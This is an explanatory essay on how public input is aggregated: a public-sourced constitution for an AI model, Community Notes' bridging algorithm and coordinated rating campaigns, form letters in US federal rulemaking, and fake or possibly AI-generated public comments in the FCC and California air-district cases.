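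### Choosing principles for an AI model

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, already trained models to follow a constitution, a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, to write a second constitution with input from the public, using Polis's score to choose the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

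They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by the product of the groups' agreement rates and kept those that scored at least 0.723. They chose this cut-off to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two models would be easier to compare. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point.

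The cut-off could exclude a statement with more supporters than one it let in. Given the sizes of the two groups, a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would have had 89% support overall but failed with a score of 0.70. A statement supported by 74% of the larger group and everyone in the smaller one would have passed with 83% support overall.

Huang and colleagues also merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not gain weight because many people had written it down. The merging did not reduce the weight of anyone's vote.

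The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When users raised contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse.

These comparisons don't show how closely the model follows what the public asked for. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, reports that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles.

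*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the experiment as a step toward more democratic AI but calls the process a kind of majority rule. The label is partly right, because people who disagreed with both groups still got a model trained on what the groups had in common. But a principle that either group rejected could not pass. Polis also couldn't protect a minority that the software had not recognized as a group, such as a few dozen patients spread across both groups.

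### How many notes appear, and how quickly

By January 2025, volunteers had proposed 1.85 million Community Notes and submitted 126.9 million ratings. About 60% of the ratings were Helpful, but Selvam and colleagues report that only 7.9% of the notes had reached Helpful status, which makes them public. Another 4% were rated Not Helpful, and the remaining 88% still needed more ratings or agreement. According to Truong and colleagues, the share of notes that became Helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

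Bridging is only partly responsible for these low figures, because many notes never get enough ratings to be judged. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), all on X's team, found in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for becoming Helpful. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that notes also succeed less often in languages with fewer notes.

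Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that the algorithm would publish many more helpful notes if it had more ratings. When each of 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When the number of ratings per note matched the real data, it typically left more than 40% unpublished, even though every rater was honest. The two simulations also differed in how much the notes varied in quality, so the shortage of ratings may not explain the whole gap.

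Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. One system built by X's team wrote 52% of the notes that became Helpful in June 2026, and the daily number of Helpful notes grew by 86% in the program's first year. But *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of proposed notes rose by 59% and ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings barely changed.

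Notes also take time to appear. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes that reached Helpful status did so an average of 21.7 hours after they were written, with a median of 6.2 hours. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note typically arrived 10.4 hours after the post, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours.

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and by Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the program's first four years, warns that delays limit the overall effect because many people see a post before its note appears.

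Most false posts never get a visible note. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it examined about the US midterm elections. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Neither figure separates posts whose notes failed because raters disagreed from posts that no one wrote a note for.

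### Accurate notes that divide people

Some accurate notes are not displayed because opponents won't endorse them. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* reports that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarizing subjects, such as national elections. This is a serious drawback, because a false claim about an election can do more harm than one about a celebrity.

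X's designers defended the rule in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview in Asterisk. Keith Coleman said they wanted notes that would be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree." Jay Baxter conceded that perhaps a note should sometimes appear without such agreement, but he argued that such a note might not change anyone's mind and that somebody might write a better one.

X's AI writer provides a limited test of the second argument. When one of its notes has not become Helpful after one hour or three hours, the system may submit a revised version. In June 2026, revisions produced a Helpful note on 5.7% of the posts for which the system submitted one, compared with 8% to 10% for first attempts. Rewriting therefore works only sometimes, but the posts that need a revision are probably harder than average, and a patient human might do better.

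The first argument assumes that a note is meant to persuade the people who reject it. A note could also inform undecided readers, and for them accuracy matters more than whether both sides like it. In the earlier example of a note about a politician, one Not Helpful rating from the right lowers an undecided reader's confidence in the note only from 50% to 36%. Agreement between opponents is strong evidence that a note is accurate, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

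If both sides send equal numbers of raters, and 90% of one side rates a note Helpful, the equation and penalties given earlier imply that the rule requires support from a little over a third of the other side. This is a modest requirement when opponents judge each note individually, but it gives them a veto if they reject everything that hurts their side, whether on their own or because somebody organizes them to do so.

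### Raters who act together

The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra has tried to organize ratings of Community Notes. After the channel posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X, a note refuting it reached Helpful status about three hours after being proposed. The channel then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Columbia Journalism Review's *as tech companies further embrace community notes* reports at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, although other raters might have turned against the note anyway.

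Truong and colleagues simulated campaigns of this kind. When about 20% of raters marked down every helpful note that favored one side, almost none of those notes appeared, and notes favoring the other side were unaffected. If the other raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, about 5% was enough. Five percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be about 58,000 people. Suppressing a whole side's notes would therefore take a large campaign, but suppressing a single note requires only enough people to change its ratings.

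When about 12% of simulated raters marked down every good note they saw, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X ignores people whose ratings match the final outcomes less than two thirds of the time, but at that point there were enough bad raters to change the outcomes. The filter can also exclude an honest person who regularly disagrees with the consensus.

Selvam and colleagues examined the opposite danger, that a group could make opponents appear to agree on a poor note. Using past data, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. None of the notes that the algorithm had clearly rated Not Helpful were this vulnerable. They modeled only the equation above, without X's other safeguards, and assumed that nobody else would respond once the note appeared.

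They also found that rating a note Not Helpful can raise its score. They call this "arguably an undesirable property," and it violates May's condition of positive responsiveness.

As a safeguard, X's software looks for people who rate the same notes in unusually similar ways and can drop their ratings entirely. A group that attacks note after note becomes easier to detect, but so does a group of friends who follow the same accounts and honestly agree.

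A newer safeguard does not require X to determine why people agree. X recalculates a note's score using only ratings from people it asked to rate, for example through a notification. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not show the note. When X asks a random 1% of contributors, a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts to have the same effect.

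This resembles a pollster's correction for who chose to take part. It would stop the patients' association from publishing a note that only its members wanted, even if they had organized openly. Any members X happened to ask would still count in full. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can only keep notes from appearing, so it would not have restored the note about Jacqueline Kennedy.

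## Form letters in United States federal rulemaking

Like Community Notes, US federal agencies invite input from anyone when they draft a regulation, but officials judge that input themselves instead of using a formula to combine it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts "data, views, or arguments" from the public, and considers the relevant points before it issues a final rule.

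*Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), explains that an agency whose rule is challenged in court must show that it considered and answered every comment that raised a significant issue. ACUS is a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures. One person who finds a serious flaw can therefore force an agency to respond or risk losing the rule, while ten thousand people who write only that they dislike the rule cannot. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

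### How agencies group identical letters

In a mass comment campaign, many people send an agency identical or nearly identical comments, usually because an advocacy group has written a letter and asked its supporters to send it. Some agencies use software to find these letters and group them. The Administrative Conference of the United States concluded, in a recommendation quoted by the software company Texifter, that agencies must consider every comment but need not have a person read each identical copy.

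Suppose the 300 members of the patients' association all send a drug regulator the same letter, warning that a proposed rule overlooks a side effect. The agency can group the letters, post one of them online and answer the warning once. Its answer would be the same if only one patient had written, so in the terms used earlier, the agency counts the letters once.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one letter from a mass campaign to represent thousands. For a 2026 rule on which waters federal law protects, Regulations.gov, the government's comment website, showed 121,798 comments received but only 2,095 posted. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found 47 sample letters from mass campaigns among the posted comments, and think these campaigns probably explain much of the gap.

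Grouping letters that are not quite identical can hide information. One of the 300 patients might add that the side effect appeared only after she started a second drug, which could matter more than the rest of the letter. ACUS therefore advised agencies in 2021 to use software that identifies the unique content of each comment. It also suggested that agencies could post only the parts that differ.

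ACUS also suggested that agencies receiving mass comments could invite organizers to file one letter with many signatures. It said agencies that post only a sample should explain how people can check that their own comments arrived, and should include the identical letters in any total they report. Agencies with the resources should also report the number of identical letters separately and consider giving the public access to all of them. The recommendations are not binding.

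Under these measures, the agency answers the argument once but still tells the public how many people made it. ACUS states in a footnote that its recommendation does not address what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side.

### Whether agencies should consider views as well as arguments

Grouping identical letters suits an agency that is collecting arguments, but it doesn't work for measuring opinion. If 10,000 people send the same letter supporting a rule and 50 people write their own letters against it, grouping produces a count of one letter for the rule and 50 against.

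The original count is also a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to comment, and many hear about a rule only because an organization tells them. The 10,000 letters may show that the supporters had a longer mailing list. An agency that wanted to know what the public thought would learn more by asking 1,000 people picked at random.

Richard Pierce, a senior fellow of ACUS, drew the stronger conclusion that the number of comments should play no part in an agency's decision. In a separate statement published with the ACUS recommendation, he blamed mass comments on a mistaken belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite. He thought letters that only state support or opposition had no value to an agency and made useful comments harder to find. His main example was a 2017 rule on net neutrality, which drew about 22 million comments, most of them fabricated.

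Nina Mendelson, another senior fellow, agreed that rulemaking is not a plebiscite but thought Pierce's view of comments was too narrow. The Act lets people submit "views" as well as data and arguments, and many laws ask agencies to weigh values. A rule on accessible bathrooms, for example, involves the dignity of people who use wheelchairs, and officials who manage public land have to balance its scenery and history against mining and logging. But public affection for an animal is not directly relevant to whether it is endangered, which depends on its habitat and chances of survival.

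Mendelson also cited the US Coast Guard, which created zones on the Great Lakes in the early 2000s to practice with live ammunition. The Coast Guard thought the plan was justified and carried little risk, but later abandoned it. Mendelson argued that it would have discovered the strong public resistance if it had seriously asked for comments.

In her view, a large number of comments is a reason to investigate. The agency might contact the communities the comments came from to find out how strongly people feel and why. Using the number this way avoids Pierce's main objection because the commenters don't have to be representative. But officials still need to know roughly how many real people wrote, which they can't learn from a single sample letter.

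Mendelson saw no reason to give letters less weight because a group suggested the wording. Companies hire lawyers to write their comments, and agencies still treat the comments as the companies' own views. The same letter sent by 300 patients would express their own views just as much, if they agreed with it.

According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation plans to use similar software. This sorting makes it easy to tally comments, though the law does not require a tally.

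### Who organizes the letters

The effect of ignoring the number of comments depends on who runs the campaigns. *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?* (Devin Judge-Lord, 2021) tests two possibilities. The first is that wealthy interests dominate mass comments, as they dominate other lobbying, and use them to create an impression of public support. The second is that groups with less money but more popular support use mass comments to bring the public into disputes they would lose if only insiders took part.

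Judge-Lord collected millions of comments that people sent to federal agencies between 2005 and 2020, under three presidents. He matched comments to campaigns by using text analysis to find shared passages, as in plagiarism detection. He combined this with hand coding to identify the coalition behind each campaign and the kind of interest it represented.

Just 100 organizations mobilized more than 80% of the comments. Most were advocacy groups that lobbied in the same public interest coalitions. Campaigns for narrow private interests were much less common. Astroturfing, or making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public support, was rare and almost always a response to a large public interest campaign on the other side.

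Discounting form letters would therefore mainly affect public interest groups. A company that files one long comment from its lawyers would lose nothing, just as a rule against large clusters would miss Olson's three firms. Studies of rulemaking consistently find that industry already has disproportionate influence, and Mendelson thought that ignoring individuals' comments would make the imbalance worse.

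Judge-Lord's results also give some reason to distrust the totals. If 100 organizations prompt four fifths of all comments, their choice of issues largely determines which rules appear to interest the public. These organizations lean toward the Democratic Party, and most commenters supported the rules proposed under Obama but opposed those proposed under Trump. An official who treated the totals as a poll would mistake the organizers' politics for a change in public opinion.

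The finding that astroturfing was rare is less certain than the finding about concentration. Researchers can use text matching to show that thousands of letters have the same source, but they still have to work out who paid for them. A hidden sponsor could be mistaken for an ordinary advocacy group. Classifying a group as serving the public interest also takes judgment, although most people could easily tell a large environmental charity from a trade association.

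Marcum and Paine found a similar concentration when they looked at rules rather than organizers. They analyzed 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 dockets, the online files that agencies keep for each rulemaking. That averages about 317 comments per docket, but few dockets are close to the average. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning a small number of dockets attract a very large share of the comments. It roughly follows a power law, although a strict power law does not fit recent years and a lognormal distribution fits the largest dockets about as well.

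The largest dockets have also become more common. Agencies published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine report that the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. Some of the early figures are unreliable because agencies moved to the website gradually and uploaded old files with the wrong dates.

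These figures leave out comments that agencies received but did not publish. A campaign of 50,000 letters counts as one comment if the agency posts a single sample, and as 50,000 if it posts them all, so the true distribution is probably even more uneven. The data also exclude agencies with their own comment systems, such as the Federal Communications Commission, which handled the net neutrality rule.

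### Whether campaigns change rules

Most mass comment campaigns are fairly small. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* gives figures for 1,244 campaigns aimed at the EPA. The median campaign produced only 408 submissions, though the average was 10,487, and just two produced more than 500,000.

The content of the letters gives agencies little to act on. Prasad contrasts them with a consumer group's comment on the Clean Power Plan, an EPA rule on power plants. That comment contained 16 pages of data, analysis and specific recommendations. Mass comments mostly express a feeling for or against the rule. A few include scientific facts or a personal experience, often because the organizer's letter suggested doing so.

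Judge-Lord cites research by Steven Balla and colleagues (2020), who found that the EPA cited form letters less often than comments by lawyers and other professionals. Form letters were also less strongly associated with changes to rules. These results suggest that the EPA largely treats comments as a source of arguments, as Pierce recommends.

However, a researcher who compares the two kinds of comment can underestimate a campaign's influence. Judge-Lord found that nearly all campaigns supported a more sophisticated lobbying effort. Suppose an environmental group files a 16-page analysis and also persuades 50,000 people to send a short letter. If the EPA adopts a change that only the analysis proposed, the researcher will credit the analysis. But the letters may have led officials to take the analysis seriously, or members of Congress to ask about it. To separate these effects, the researcher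 would need to compare it with similar analyses that had no campaign behind them.

Judge-Lord found clearer signs of influence on what agencies write. In *Conclusion*, a later chapter of the same research, he reports that agencies are much more likely to discuss distributive justice (who gains and who loses) when commenters raise it, and that the likelihood increases as more people raise it. A person who repeats a point that hundreds of others have made may therefore still affect what an agency discusses. But an agency can discuss a concern in the introduction to a rule without changing the rule, so this is weaker evidence of influence than a change in policy would be.

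Campaigns may also affect how long rulemaking takes. Judge-Lord cites Cary Coglianese and Stuart Shapiro, who suggested this earlier, but studies of more than a few examples are recent.

### How a form field inflated the count

In the spring of 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, proposed new rules for federal grants. The rules would let political appointees decide which research the government funds, according to McKenzie (2026), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics. McKenzie reported 496,769 comments, and Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million. Both figures matched the total on Regulations.gov.

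Anyone could have inflated that total. When people attached a file to a comment, the website asked whether the file contained comments from more than one person or organization. Those who answered yes could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the count. In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Abigail Haddad and Christopher Marcum described testing this on a docket about public land. The docket had 310 comments when they entered 999,999, and by the next day it showed more than a million.

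Haddad and Marcum argued in July that the true number of comments on the grants rule was probably close to the roughly 50,000 that OMB had posted. This estimate was much too low, as OMB had posted 164,654 by October, when the total received was 496,606. Haddad and Marcum now treat the posted number as the true number.

Some of the 332,000 missing comments may be real signatures, because the field existed so that an organization filing a petition could report how many people had signed it. But the total doesn't distinguish real signatures from made-up ones. Journalists could have said that at least 164,654 comments had arrived. That is still an extraordinary response, equal to about 0.8% of all the comments in Marcum and Paine's 62,432 dockets.

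To see whether other dockets had the same problem, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most of these rules, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. The most extreme exception was a maintenance order for one Airbus model, with 656,575 comments received and four posted. Rules of this kind usually attract a handful of comments. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated the number received, but they could think of no other explanation.

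The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on September 4, 2026. Six days later it changed the description of the total to say that the number includes unpublished submissions. It did not correct the old totals.

The fix has a disadvantage for honest organizers. Outdoor Life describes a petition that the conservation group Ducks Unlimited filed as one comment with 100,277 signatures. ACUS had encouraged this practice, which spares officials from handling each signature as a separate file. But if a petition now adds only one to the public total, a group that wants a large number has a reason to tell its members to file separately.

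A reader, apparently Judge-Lord, raised this objection under Haddad and Marcum's July post. He had checked every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to contain more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only in those that did not come from legitimate organizations. Groups that lobby an agency repeatedly do not want to be caught lying to it. He proposed letting only registered organizations upload comments in bulk, for example by requiring a tax number. This would keep most honest petitions and deter most pranks, but patients in an informal group without a tax number would have to file separately.

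The posted comments on the grants rule also show how much the effect of discounting form letters can depend on who used them. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* describes an analysis of roughly the first 51,000 comments, of which about 94% opposed the rule and 6% supported it. Form letters made up only about 16% of all the comments, but nearly nine in ten of the supportive ones came from a single source. Counting each form letter once would reduce support from about 6% to about 1%.

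Tech Policy Press concludes that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a comment can be part of a campaign without being a form letter. A university or scientific society might have asked its members to write in their own words, and many could have done so easily. Supporters with less practice writing to the government may have relied more on the template. A rule that discounts similar text therefore favors people who know how to rephrase a letter.

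### Labels for mass comments under H.R. 9643

Congress has considered making agencies identify these letters. In July 2026, Representative Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced H.R. 9643, the Comment Integrity and Management Act. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, then proposed a complete replacement text. This version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), has three main requirements for agencies:

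- **Human verification:** check, as far as possible, whether a human being is submitting each electronic comment.
- **Labels:** decide, where practicable, whether it is a mass comment and, if so, mark every public copy in a form that both people and software can read.
- **Published policies:** set out how they will post and consider mass comments and computer-generated ones.

The first requirement concerns who files a comment rather than who writes it, so a real person could still submit text that software wrote. The bill also asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report on how to identify computer-generated comments, but it does not require agencies to label them. Agencies would therefore label a patient's copy of her association's letter, but might not label an original letter that a chatbot wrote for someone.

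The bill defines a mass comment as one that belongs to "an organized submission of a large volume of identical, or substantively identical, comments" from different signatories or entities. It does not specify how many comments make a large volume, or how an agency should tell an organized campaign from people who copied a letter they saw online, although the text would look the same in both cases. Comments that people write in their own words in response to an organizer's appeal would not count as mass comments, as long as they differed enough in substance.

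If agencies had applied this definition to the grants rule, they would probably have labeled most of the supportive comments and about one in eight of the opposing ones. A reader might then have concluded that only the supporters had organized.

The bill does not tell agencies to discount mass comments. Its purpose clause calls them a "vital part" of the process, and under a later clause nothing in the bill affects how an agency considers them. The later clause protects campaigns from a new legal penalty, but it also leaves existing practices unchanged, including answering thousands of letters as one. It is also in tension with the duty to write a policy on how the agency will consider mass comments. An agency could presumably use that policy to give them no weight, and the labels would help its software filter them out.

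OMB would have 240 days to issue guidance on identifying and labeling mass comments. It had just received one of the largest responses on Regulations.gov to one of its own rules, so it would be advising agencies on a form of opposition it also faces.

In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Comer says the bill would give agencies the flexibility to manage large numbers of mostly identical comments. Higgins is mainly concerned about false profiles, such as one person sending the same comment under many names. Human verification might catch some of these. If Judge-Lord's results still hold, labels on mass comments would mostly mark comments from real people.

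Higgins also said he had changed the language to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill." The committee approved an amended version 24 to 19 on July 22, 2026. In 2024 the House had passed an earlier version under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but the Senate did not vote on it. The 2026 committee vote suggests support had narrowed. LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) lists sponsors only from Higgins's party for the new bill, and in August still showed the committee vote as the latest action.

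ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026, when it began looking for consultants to study how agencies receive, publish, analyze and answer comments, including with AI, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it asked the public for information by December 28, according to PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). Its members expect to consider recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028. The announced scope does not explicitly include how much the number of comments should matter, the question that ACUS set aside in 2021 and that Mendelson had urged it to take up soon.

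## Public comments written by software or filed in other people's names

Unlike the 300 patients' form letters, most of the 2017 comments on net neutrality did not come from real people who had agreed to send them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was planning to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster access to customers. It received more than 22 million comments. According to the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021), the New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

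About 8.5 million of the fakes supported repeal and came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. Common Dreams (2021) quotes the attorney general's account of how it worked. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents for each fake comment, and ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Charter and Comcast. It hired marketing companies known as lead generators, which were supposed to use gift cards and sweepstakes to attract people to their websites and sign them up. Nearly all of these companies made up people's responses instead.

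The attorney general's office also found about 9.3 million fake comments on the other side. A 19-year-old college student submitted most of them, using automated software and invented names. The two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments, but nobody reading the docket in 2017 could have known that.

Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. In 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal, three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the industry had spent on the campaign.

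### The South Coast vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but the proposed rules drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform."

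Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This connection does not prove that the gas company paid for the campaign, because the firm has more than 100 clients and Klink didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

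The organizers describe an ordinary campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If everyone who responded sent one message, about one person in 25 responded, a believable rate for people who have joined campaigns before. Klink said the aim was to inform residents about the cost of the rules and make it easy for them to object.

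District staff had reasons to doubt this account. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes an email that thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Neither oddity proves fraud, because a careless template could explain the first and a platform that sends email for its users could explain the second.

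### What five replies can show

The district wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to check whether they knew about the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

If those five were a random sample of all the senders, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of fabricated messages would run from 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails. The true uncertainty is greater because 167 people did not answer. The fabricated share of the 172 could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 had sent their emails, to almost 99%, if none had.

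The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. Someone whose name had been misused might be more likely to reply, out of surprise or anger, or might never see the question because the email address was false too. If only 1% of the 20,000 messages were fabricated, a random group of 172 would still include at least three of them about a quarter of the time. Three denials are therefore compatible with a low rate of fabrication, especially if victims were much more likely to answer. Some people who denied sending a message might also have approved it on a campaign website and later forgotten.

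The low response rate was a bigger problem than the small sample. If the district had chosen 172 people at random and all of them had answered, it could have estimated the fabricated share to within about 7.5 percentage points.

The district rightly concluded that it had too few replies to judge the whole batch, although three denials are a good reason to investigate further. A coalition of California cities and counties went beyond the evidence when it told the legislature that "many" of the people contacted had not known about the messages, and that the consultant had used AI to generate all 20,000. The Los Angeles Times had written that it wasn't clear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger has since denied that the campaign used any, but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalize messages.

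### Whether the emails decided the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink went further and said the platform "made the ultimate difference," but this was in a sponsored article, where he had reason to exaggerate.

The board was under plenty of other pressure:

- **Legal threats:** In the weeks before the vote, US Attorney Bill Essayli warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
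- **Organized opposition:** Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against the rules. Takemura reports that Southern California Gas and its allies spread misleading information and encouraged mayors to object.
- **Public testimony:** About 250 people joined the board meeting in person or online. Many opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes, while supporters spoke about air quality.

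If two members had changed sides, the result would have been reversed, so any of these or the emails could have been decisive. Even a complete list of the fabricated emails would not show how the board would have voted without them.

The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a March letter asking the state attorney general and four district attorneys to look into the case. Takemura reported the same month that no formal investigation had begun. In June, a legislative committee's account of the case still relied on newspaper reports.

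### Letters to the Bay Area air district

A similar dispute in the San Francisco area concerns rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Opponents used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. According to Takemura, ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid a software company that sent at least 85 letters. The ten denials here are stronger evidence than the three in Southern California because the known campaign is much smaller.

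Green also obtained lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning against the rules. The Council did not say what the money was for, and Chevron did not comment. Takemura dates the disputed emails to 2025, so the payment came after at least some of them and may be unrelated.

The letters had asked for more study of the costs before the rules took effect. In the spring of 2026, the district's staff recommended waiting another year. Green says the staff took note of the local opposition, but, as in Southern California, it's hard to isolate the letters' effect.

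### Why varied wording defeats a discount on similar text

CiviClick offers on its website to help clients create custom letters in place of the repetitive ones that campaigns usually send. This matters for agencies that group comments by their wording. Suppose the 300 members of the patients' association openly send a drug regulator the same letter against a rule, while a consultant on the other side has a chatbot write 300 different letters in favor and files them under strangers' names. Without grouping, the tally is 300 to 300. If the agency treats identical letters as one comment, the members are reduced to a single comment while all 300 fake letters still count, and the tally becomes 300 to 1 in favor of the rule.

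The agency could try grouping comments by meaning instead, which the words "substantively identical" in H.R. 9643 might allow. The consultant's letters would then count as one if they all made the same argument. But letters from patients who had never met and had each noticed the same side effect would also count as one, so the agency would be discounting agreement even when people reached it independently.

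Rewording a letter has little effect on an agency that only collects arguments, but inventing experience is more dangerous. If the consultant's letters described 300 different patients who had done well on the drug, they would look like 300 separate observations, and the agency would have to find out whether the patients existed. An official who contacted the supposed patients, as Mendelson recommended, would soon find that they knew nothing about the letters.

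A person can authorize a comment that a machine wrote, and a consultant can write a fake one by hand, so software that detects AI writing does not solve the problem. The table assumes that the detector makes no mistakes.

| Comment | Did the named person authorize it? | Grouped as similar text? | Flagged as AI writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member sends the association's own letter | Yes | Yes | No |
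| A member asks a chatbot to write her letter | Yes | No | Yes |
| A consultant files one handwritten template under many strangers' names | No | Yes | No |
| A consultant files AI-varied letters under strangers' names | No | No | Yes |

Text matching counts against the member who sends the association's letter and misses the AI-varied fakes, while the AI detector counts against the member who used a chatbot and misses the copied fakes. Combining the tests doesn't help, because an agency that rejected every comment flagged by either test would reject all four, and one that rejected only comments flagged by both would reject none.

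Real detectors also make mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments are AI-written fakes and people wrote the rest themselves. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 450 fakes and 475 genuine comments, so more than half of the flagged comments would be genuine.

### Identity checks, sampling and sponsor disclosure

A better approach is to look for evidence outside the text. After the South Coast vote, Nastri said the district was considering a more aggressive check of the emails and a secure portal for future comments. A portal that required each person to confirm a comment before filing it would make it much harder to use strangers' names in bulk. It would not block openly organized campaigns, since 300 patients who each confirmed the same letter could all file it.

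Identity checks can also keep real people out. California's Brown Act, which covers local government meetings, lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address. A patient might not want a public record of her illness, just as the NAACP's members did not want Alabama to have their names. The timing of the check also matters. If the South Coast district had kept only the comments whose senders confirmed them afterward, it would have kept two of the 172 and could have thrown out many genuine ones.

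Sampling bothers far fewer people. If someone had misused the names on 10% of the messages, 30 replies from randomly chosen senders would include at least one denial 96% of the time. With a larger sample, officials could correct the total without working out which emails were fake. If 200 randomly chosen senders answered and half denied writing, officials could count 20,000 emails as about 10,000. But people have to answer, and hardly anyone did in Southern California. Phone calls might get more answers than emails. The district could also ask the organizer to show how and when each person in the sample approved their message, which a platform with honest records should be able to do.

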